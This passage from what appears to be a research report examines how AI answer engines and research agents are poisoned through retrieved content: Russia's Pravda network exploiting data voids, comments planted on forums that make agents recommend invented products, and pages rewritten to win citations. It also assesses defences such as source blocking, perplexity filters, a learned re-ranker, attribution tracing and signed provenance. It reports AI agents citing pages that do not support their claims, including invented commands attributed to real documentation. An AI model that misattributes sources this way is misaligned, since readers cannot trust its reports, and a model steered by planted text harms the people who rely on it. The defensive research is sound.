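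| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Specific claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

They concluded that the links appeared because of data voids, subjects with little reliable coverage, and not because of successful grooming. They argued that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared for all types of question.

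The evidence for data voids is good, but it doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. Someone who wanted chatbots to retrieve false stories would do best to write about details that nobody else covers. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many such gaps, whether or not it plans to, and the researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. The chatbots didn't link to the network for well-covered claims, which suggests that volume alone isn't enough to displace reliable reporting.

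The audit is also small, and not all its findings are reassuring. About a third of the answers with Pravda links presented the sites as one side in a set of conflicting reports. Thirty answers linked to Pravda without supporting the false claim, and only one of them explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation.

Later tests have narrowed the disagreement. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, and six repeated the invented story as fact, The Decoder reported. The test covered only one claim, but it was a little-covered claim about a small country, the kind on which the data-void explanation predicts that chatbots will fail. An article in Lawfare that draws on NewsGuard's tests also treats data voids as a central part of the problem.

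In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots. Half the questions assumed the false story was true. About three quarters of the time, the chatbots debunked the stories. They failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries in search engines failed more often than either. Google objected that questions like these are rare.

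The remaining quarter isn't comparable with the academic audit's 5%, because NPR counted muddled answers as failures, while the audit counted only answers that confirmed the false claim. Other academic audits, by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found failure rates in a similar range to NewsGuard's. Wack also found more errors where reliable sources are sparse and questionable ones are common, which fits both explanations.

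These tests mostly concern retrieval, because the chatbots could search the web. They provide little evidence about whether the network has affected what models learn in training. To test this, researchers could ask the same questions with search switched off, and compare each model's answers about false stories the network published before the model's training data ended with its answers about similar stories published afterwards.

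The network's text can also reach a model through sites that developers trust more. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the comments that X users attach to misleading posts. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of TildeOpen, an open language model for European languages, excluded the network's sites from their training data. Filtering by domain can exclude those sites, but not text that a Wikipedia editor has copied from them.

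## Filtering sources and answers after retrieval

The operator of an answer engine can't stop people from planting text on forums, but it can drop whole websites from the retrieved results, screen the text of each page, check the finished answer, or show no AI answer at all.

### Dropping whole websites

The bluntest filter discards every page from certain domains, as a customer's list of blocked sites does. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM, one of the research agents they had attacked with planted comments, by blocking Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. Blocking these sites stops their attack completely, because no report named the invented product unless the planted text had reached the agent.

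Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the missing pages. Across the 176 questions, it retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. A language model trained as a grader scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26.

Complete protection lowered the score by only 0.04 points, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the score misses much of the damage, because it mostly reflects how well the language model writes up whatever sources it has. They also measured how much the sources differed in meaning, which fell only slightly, from 0.604 to 0.585. That measure doesn't fully capture the difference between a first-person account and an official page. These objections are fair, but they don't show that the real loss is large. Finding out would require checking whether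 particular useful facts disappear from the reports.

In the marrowleaf example, the pharmacist's warning would disappear, but a grader who hadn't seen the thread could still give the report full marks.

An attacker could also move to a smaller forum that isn't on the list, or break into an ordinary website.

Google chose a milder version after AI Overviews recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza. In a May 2024 blog post, *AI Overviews*, the company traced such answers to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", but added that forums are often a great source of first-hand information. Google therefore limited user-generated content only in responses that could offer misleading advice. It also limited satire and humour.

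Satire needs a separate filter because it can appear on respectable sites. When people asked AI Overviews how many rocks they should eat, one of the few pages on the subject was a joke article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Blocking forums would not have removed that page, and a company that works with geologists might score well for authority on rocks.

In March 2025 Google launched What People Suggest, a feature for American phone users that used AI to collect health tips from people with similar conditions on Reddit, Quora and X. A year later Google confirmed that it had dropped the feature, according to KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers* (2026). TechSpot reported that Google insists the decision had nothing to do with safety or quality, so the removal is weak evidence that Google now trusts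 forums less.

### Screening each text

An engine can keep the forum and check each page for planted text, most obviously by asking a language model whether each extract looks like manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would add 7% to 11% to their agents' model calls if it covered only user-generated pages, and 33% to 61% if it covered every page. They did not measure how many planted comments such a model would catch. A smaller program trained for the task would use less computation per page, but nobody has a collection of labelled examples to train it on.

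A cheaper screen uses perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of *L* words, it is

exp( −(1/*L*) · Σ ln *p*(word | the words before it) ).

If a model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. Text that a program has optimised to steer a model is often gibberish with very high perplexity, so a filter can catch it by removing everything above a threshold.

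Zhang and colleagues tested three measures of this kind on 300 forum extracts with planted text and 300 without. The best scored 0.675, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model had written the planted text, which was more fluent than what people type on forums. A standard filter would therefore tend to discard honest comments and keep the planted ones. Reversing the filter would do only a little better than chance, and would penalise people who write clearly.

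The content of the planted text doesn't reveal that it was planted, either. The sentence that recommended Sol Azteca, the invented restaurant near Austin, is false only because the restaurant doesn't exist. A happy customer might write the same sentence about a real restaurant.

### How many honest pages a detector discards

Even a detector that catches every poisoned page can discard far more honest pages than poisoned ones, because most pages are honest. Suppose one page in a thousand is poisoned and the detector also flags 5% of honest pages. Out of 1,000 pages, it discards the one poisoned page and about 50 honest ones (0.05 × 999), so only about 2% of the discarded pages are poisoned.

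In general, the number of honest pages discarded for each poisoned page caught is

*f* · (1 − *b*) / (*c* · *b*),

where *b* is the share of pages that are poisoned, *f* the false-alarm rate and *c* the share of poisoned pages that the detector catches. If the detector above catches only 80% of them, it discards 62 honest pages per catch. To get down to one honest page per catch with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.1%.

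The result depends heavily on *b*. If a seller has planted one of the four pages about an obscure supplement, *b* is 1/4, and the same 5% false-alarm rate removes only 0.15 honest pages for each planted page caught. Screening therefore makes most sense for questions that few pages answer and that someone has a reason to target. But losing an honest page does the most harm on those questions, because it may be the only page with a particular warning.

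In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran a perplexity filter on search results in which a program had rewritten one page in ten to attract citations. The filter flagged 15 of the 616 rewritten pages and 252 of the 5,544 honest ones, or about 17 honest pages for each rewritten page. If only one page in a thousand were rewritten, the same rates would give nearly 1,900 honest pages flagged for each rewritten page.

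### A filter with learned rules

Li and colleagues published their own defence, GEO Defender, in September 2026. It targets pages that programs have rewritten with statistics, references and authoritative phrasing without changing the facts. These pages contain no false claims or hidden commands for a filter to find.

The system first re-ranks ten retrieved pages and passes on the top five. Li and colleagues started with a small existing re-ranker and trained it on pairs, using a method based on direct preference optimisation. In each pair, an honest page should beat a rewritten one. The training works on the correction to each page's share of the ranking weight,

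*r* = ln(new share / old share).

If training cuts the share of the seller's rewritten list from 40% to 10%, the list's correction is ln(10%/40%) = −1.39. Training pushes the corrections of honest pages above those of rewritten pages. It also penalises differences between the corrections of two honest pages, so their order stays roughly the same.

The model that writes the answer then receives the five pages and a list of rules in plain language. It must treat each page in one of three ways:

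- *keep*: use it as ordinary evidence
- *suspicious keep*: use it only as a fallback
- *filter*: do not use or cite it.

The middle label reduces a page's weight. Even the "filter" label is only an instruction that leaves the page in the model's context, and only the re-ranker removes pages.

The rules come from 36 practice cases, made from 12 questions, each with one page rewritten in three ways. An analysing model first drafts up to ten rules from six staged cases, which include correct filtering, honest pages wrongly filtered out, and no filtering. The writing model then uses the current rules to answer the other 30 cases in batches of ten. After each batch, the analysing model is told which pages were rewritten and compares the successes with the failures. Failures include answers that relied on a rewritten page and answers that discarded useful honest evidence. The analysing model then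 proposes rules to add, change, merge or delete, and a simple program checks that the proposals are valid. Some rules describe signs of manipulation, while others protect honest pages that resemble manipulated ones.

Across five writing models and 616 test cases, the share of answers citing the rewritten page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5. The last column compares the number of citations to honest pages with the number when no page was rewritten.

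| Defence | Answers citing the rewritten page | Citations to honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 43.7% | 87.4% |
| General warning in the prompt | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Re-ranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Learned rules only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Re-ranker and rules | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The general warning made GPT-5.5 cite all kinds of sources less, whereas the re-ranker was much more selective. Answer quality hardly changed. The defended answers averaged −0.01 on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means as good as an answer written without an attack.

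The system can recognise a style, but these results don't show that it protects readers from falsehoods, because the rewritten pages were as accurate as the originals. The defence may also overcorrect. Without it, the rewritten page was among the top five in 56% of cases, barely more than the 50% expected of an average page among ten. The defence cuts the page's citations to 6%, which probably leaves it worse off than if nobody had rewritten it. If the health agency hired an editor to add statistics and references to its marrowleaf page, the system might push that page down too.

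The defence also worked against four rewriting methods it had not seen before, though less consistently against two of them. But Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to it. Their code is public, so the marrowleaf seller could run a copy and keep rewriting the list until the copy no longer demotes it. The seller could also use the rules that protect honest pages as a guide to what to imitate. Rules learned with one model worked well with the others, which helps defenders, but a page written to satisfy one set of rules might then satisfy several. Operators could respond by learning new rules regularly, since this takes few examples and no retraining of the writing model.

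### Checking the finished answer

If planted text gets past these filters, a filter that looked for unusual reports would also miss it, because the poisoned reports closely resemble clean ones. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully poisoned report with a clean report on the same question. For Co-STORM, the average embedding similarity was 0.857, where 1 means the embeddings are the same. Clean reports on different questions within the same topic averaged only 0.723. Results for the other two agents were similar.

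The comparison fails because the attack changes so little of the report. Co-STORM's reports are about 550 words long, and a planted comment may add just one recommendation, which the agent writes in the same style as the rest. The test somewhat favors the attacker, since reports on different questions should differ anyway. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would be stricter, but a live engine wouldn't have a report known to be clean.

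An engine could instead write a second report without any forum pages and look for claims that disappear. This would catch Sol Azteca, but it would also flag the pharmacist's warning, so someone would still have to find out which claim was true.

Asking an agent to check its own work also has limits. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested ten agents and found that defensive prompts made them verify more, but the extra checking rarely helped an agent recover once it had adopted a false claim. The agents also became worse at recognising bad evidence as false claims became more plausible and seemed to have more support.

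Google removes some finished overviews under its content policies. In its 2024 post, it reported violations on fewer than one in 7 million distinct queries that produced an overview. That figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so it doesn't measure how often overviews are wrong.

### Showing no AI answer

When an engine can't produce a safe answer, it can show only ordinary search results. In 2024, Google tightened the conditions for showing overviews on health questions, got better at detecting nonsensical questions that shouldn't get one, and restricted overviews for queries where they hadn't proved helpful. It also said it aimed not to show overviews for hard news.

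In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI health overviews about liver blood tests listed normal ranges without accounting for age, sex or ethnicity. Health professionals warned that people with serious liver disease could think their results were normal and delay follow-up care, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

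Google then removed the overviews for two searches about normal liver test results. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search produced an overview anymore. But Storyboard18 reported that variations such as "lft reference range" still did at first. Google told the Guardian that it doesn't comment on individual removals and works on broad improvements when overviews lack context, according to Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information*.

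A block on particular wordings is precise but can miss the same question phrased differently. Blocking a whole category works better if the engine can recognise the category. Google tried overviews for searches such as "dermatologist near me" but had removed them entirely by December 2025, according to BrightEdge's *Healthcare and AI Overviews*, which uses the search-marketing company's own data.

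Google has not removed AI Overviews from health searches in general. Ahrefs found them on 44.1% of medical queries that could affect a reader's wellbeing, more than twice the rate for all queries in its data, Search Engine Journal reported. The most recent sign, though indirect, is that Google has begun to allow ads for certain pharmaceutical products within AI Overviews and AI Mode, as *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in October 2026. Google would have little use for such ads if it planned to stop answering health questions.

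Google can also keep an answer and add a warning, but readers may not notice it. In the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reported that Google gives too little prominence to warnings that its medical advice may be wrong.

Courts may give Google a stronger reason to withhold answers. A Munich court ruled against Google after AI Overviews falsely linked two local publishers to scams, and Google is contesting the decision, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). If companies are liable for what their models write, their safest response may be to show fewer answers about named people and businesses, even if that means withholding accurate warnings about scams.

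When an engine withholds an answer, the pages behind it remain available. Someone who asks whether marrowleaf is safe and gets no overview will still see the ordinary results, which may include the seller's list. They can also open the forum thread and read down to the pharmacist's reply.

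## Tracing what an answer was based on

The links in an engine's answer are the reader's main evidence of where each claim came from. Suppose an answer gives a daily dose of marrowleaf and links to a health agency. The reader may want to know whether the agency's page contains that dose, whether the model took the dose from that page, and whether the page comes from the agency. Confirming one of these doesn't confirm the others.

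Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

### Does the page support the sentence?

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of support. Citation recall is the share of an answer's factual sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentences. A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

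Here is a made-up answer of three sentences:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Support |
|---|---|---|
| In a forty-person trial, scientists saw no serious harm over eight weeks. | Newspaper | Full |
| The evidence is too thin to judge marrowleaf's safety, and it may interact with blood thinners. | Agency, forum thread | Partial from each, full together |
| A typical dose is 500 mg a day. | Agency | None |

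Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 67%. Three of the four citations count as supporting, so precision is 75%. If the engine cited the seller's list for the dose instead, both scores would rise to 100%, although the dose would still come from the product's seller.

In early 2023, human annotators applied these measures to answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Answers that people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected this was because some engines copied closely from their sources, which made the sentences easy to support but often less relevant to the question.

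### Recent audits

The links in AI answers now mostly work and lead to pages on the right subject, but those pages often lack the specific fact they are cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages. The share of claims that the cited page supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

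When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up facts as they gathered more material.

The scoring was strict. A language model judged the claims and counted uncertain cases as failures. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it was intended only for the last one. Other tests give very different figures, so no single number describes how accurate citations are now. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark with citation accuracy of 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

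The most detailed figures for AI Overviews come from Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, including ones that check claims. Oumi tested the overviews for the New York Times on short factual questions with known answers. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that 91% of 1,609 overviews gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. The cited text supported 67% of individual claims. Oumi's program compared the claims with the extracts that Google's links pointed to, so a claim could fail even if the rest of the page supported it.

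On 158 questions that Oumi tested before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%. Answers that were correct but not fully supported rose from 37% to 56% of the total. The Times article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but those shares would be 42% and 60%. Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for.

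One overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page that gave no date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers about the news from the free versions of four assistants. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many links as "ceremonial citations", which look like research but don't support the claims.

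The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which may have made Gemini look worse than it would in ordinary use. In one answer, Gemini repeatedly credited claims to CBC News but linked only to other organisations. The answers also date from May and June 2025, so they are a poor guide to today's products.

In medicine, some AI systems now rarely invent references but still cite the wrong papers. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations from AI agents working on biomedical questions. Only 0.7% had made-up identifiers, but 15.9% of the real papers did not support the claims they were cited for, which a test that checked only whether the papers existed would have missed.

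*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 49.34% of the model's orthopaedic citations had fully correct bibliographic details. Even a small typo counted as an error, so the result is less alarming than it sounds, but it doesn't measure whether the papers supported the claims. An audit of five chatbots in BMJ Open found that none gave a fully accurate list of references, according to pharmacy.biz's *Chatbots provide inaccurate, incomplete medical information*. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the researchers asked the questions in February 2025.

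Checking by hand whether cited sources support an answer is slow, so Wu, Wu and colleagues automated it in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reported 88% agreement between their system and the consensus of three doctors.

Even when a citation passes, the source may be inadequate for what the reader intends to do. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats this as a separate question from whether the source supports the claim. The newspaper's article supports the sentence about the eight-week trial, but it isn't an adequate basis for someone on blood thinners to take marrowleaf every day.

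In systems with several agents, an error can reach the reader with a citation to an official source. In one example from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a research agent invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including commands that aren't in the documentation, and cited the real documentation for it. In another, a lead agent accurately copied figures and their citation from a research agent's notes, but the cited page did not support the figures. Comparing the report with the notes would not have revealed the mistake.

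### Did the page cause the sentence?

A model can write a sentence from memory and then look for a page that supports it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. It defines a citation as faithful only if the cited page was among the retrieved documents, supports the sentence and affected what the model wrote.

In one paper's example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so. The answer looks the same whether the model read the fact there or already knew it. If it already knew, it may also cite a page that only mentions Berlin's nightlife, because the word "Berlin" matches. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning the model hadn't based its answer on the cited page. That is the highest figure found, not an average for current engines.

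Some systems add links after writing an answer, so the links can't show how the answer was produced. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* describes one such feature in Gemini, which let users double-check an answer by searching for similar content. The linked page was not necessarily the one Gemini had used.

Comparing answers with and without a page reveals its influence, and Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed an efficient way to do this. Their program splits the text in the model's context into sources, usually single sentences, and removes random groups of them. Each time, it computes the probability *p* that the model would write the same statement from what remains. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

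ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if the program removed it. The weight *w*ᵢ measures how much the source contributed. The formula uses log-odds because a sum can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

Suppose the statement is "a typical dose is 500 mg a day", and treat two of the marrowleaf pages as one source each. The program might find these probabilities:

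| Pages in the context | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Seller and agency | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Seller only | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| Agency only | 0.13 | −1.90 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 |

Adding the seller's list raises the log-odds by 4.10 whether or not the agency's page is included, and adding the agency's page raises them by 0.30. These increases are the two weights, and *b* is −2.20.

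Two pages have only four possible combinations, but 98 sentences have far too many to try. In one example of that size, 32 random removals were enough for a good fit. Usually only a few sources matter to a statement, so the program uses a fitting method called LASSO, which sets most of the weights to zero.

The formula is only an approximation when pages repeat each other. Suppose a second seller also gives the 500 mg dose, and the probability is 0.90 if at least one seller's page is present and 0.10 if neither is. Removing one page at a time would suggest that neither matters. Random removal sometimes takes out both, so it gives each page a weight of about 2.20. But the fitted formula predicts a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.90 when only one of the pages is present.

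Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open-weight models. It predicted the effects of removing text better than methods based on attention weights or similarity of meaning. It also identified a planted instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. An operator could use ContextCite to pick out text for a person to inspect, but influence alone doesn't show that text is malicious.

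ContextCite can trace mistakes that no page supports. If the model misread the newspaper's "eight weeks" as "eighteen", a search for supporting text would find nothing, but removing sentences from the model's input should still show that the answer drew on the newspaper. The method needs the exact text the model received and the probabilities it computed, which outsiders usually can't get from a commercial engine.

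If removing all the retrieved pages hardly changes a sentence, the model probably learned it in training. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for the longest word-for-word matches with a model's output, then ranks the documents that contain them.

Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. A match also doesn't prove that the model learned a claim from that document, since thousands of others may contain the same phrase. And the search needs access to the training data, which most commercial developers keep secret.

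### Is the page what it appears to be?

A digital signature can show who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. A widely used standard is C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Suppose the health agency uses it to sign a leaflet on marrowleaf. The signing works as follows:

1. The agency's software records statements about the leaflet, called assertions, such as who made it and how they edited it. One assertion contains a hash, a short code computed from the leaflet's contents that changes if the contents do.
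2. The software puts references to the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key.
3. It bundles the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest, which usually travels with the file.

To verify the leaflet, a program first looks for the manifest and the claim. As C2PA sets out, it then checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether anyone has revoked the signer's credential. It also checks the assertions, any earlier files that went into the leaflet, and finally the contents. If someone has changed "too thin to judge" to "safe", the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

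A forger can avoid this by removing the manifest. The verifying program then finds nothing to check, and the altered leaflet looks like any unsigned file. A missing manifest is weak evidence of forgery as long as most files don't have one. An answer engine can also lose the manifest when it extracts a few sentences for the model, so it needs to verify the file first and keep the result.

The signature normally comes from the company that made the software or device, not from the author, according to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024). That draft proposes an extra assertion that lets people prove they control a digital identity. If forums supported something similar for comments, the pharmacist could prove a professional qualification without relying on a username.

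None of this shows that a page is true. The seller could sign "The 7 Best Marrowleaf Supplements of 2026" and pass every check, because the list does come from the seller. C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity, so someone still has to decide how far to trust that signer. In the earlier formula for weighting sources, a signature helps an engine work out whose accuracy *p* to use, but it doesn't raise *p*.

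Signatures also won't reveal most AI-written pages, because a seller who generates fifty articles has no reason to label them. An audit of AI-written pages among an engine's sources therefore has to rely on a detector, and the result depends on the detector's errors. If it flags a share *m* of the cited pages, catches a share *c* of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the actual share is

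(*m* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*).

Suppose a detector flags 12% of cited pages and catches 90% of the AI-written ones. If it also wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages, about 8% of the cited pages are AI-written. If it wrongly flags 10%, about 2.5% are. The 12% is therefore little guide to how common AI-written pages are unless the audit also reports the detector's error rates.

Circular evidence is a greater danger to an answer engine than AI authorship, which doesn't determine whether a page is accurate. A website might base an article on an engine's answer about marrowleaf, and the engine might later cite that article. The citation may fully support the engine's sentence, but the article only repeats the earlier answer and adds no evidence.

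### What visible citations reveal about source weights

Suppose two engines each cite the health agency in 30% of their answers about supplements. The first engine's search always returns the agency's page, but its model cites the page only 30% of the time. The second engine's search returns the page 30% of the time, and its model always cites it. Authority may strongly affect the first engine's ranking and the second engine's model, but an outsider who counts citations can't tell the engines apart.

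If an engine discloses the pages it retrieved, as ChatGPT does through its API, an outsider can tell which of them it cited. That doesn't show why those pages ranked highly or which of them influenced the answer. Perplexity once gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK a list of 19 web addresses but referred to only three of them in its text, and ChatGPT often names brands that none of its cited pages mention.

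Relabelling experiments can measure how a model responds to a publisher's name, but they don't include the live engine's ranking. Publishers could test the whole system by removing some of their own pages. Suppose the health agency has 200 pages on herbs, each with one distinctive fact. It could remove a random 100 and compare how often facts from the two groups appear in answers over the next few months. A large difference would show that the pages influence the engine, whether or not it cites them.

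Even this would measure the effect of the pages as a whole, not the weight given to the agency's authority. To isolate that weight, someone would have to publish the same new text on sites that differ only in their standing, but real sites also differ in how often crawlers visit them. Laws that make search companies disclose their main ranking criteria could help narrow down the explanations, but the disclosures need not cover preferences a model picked up in training.
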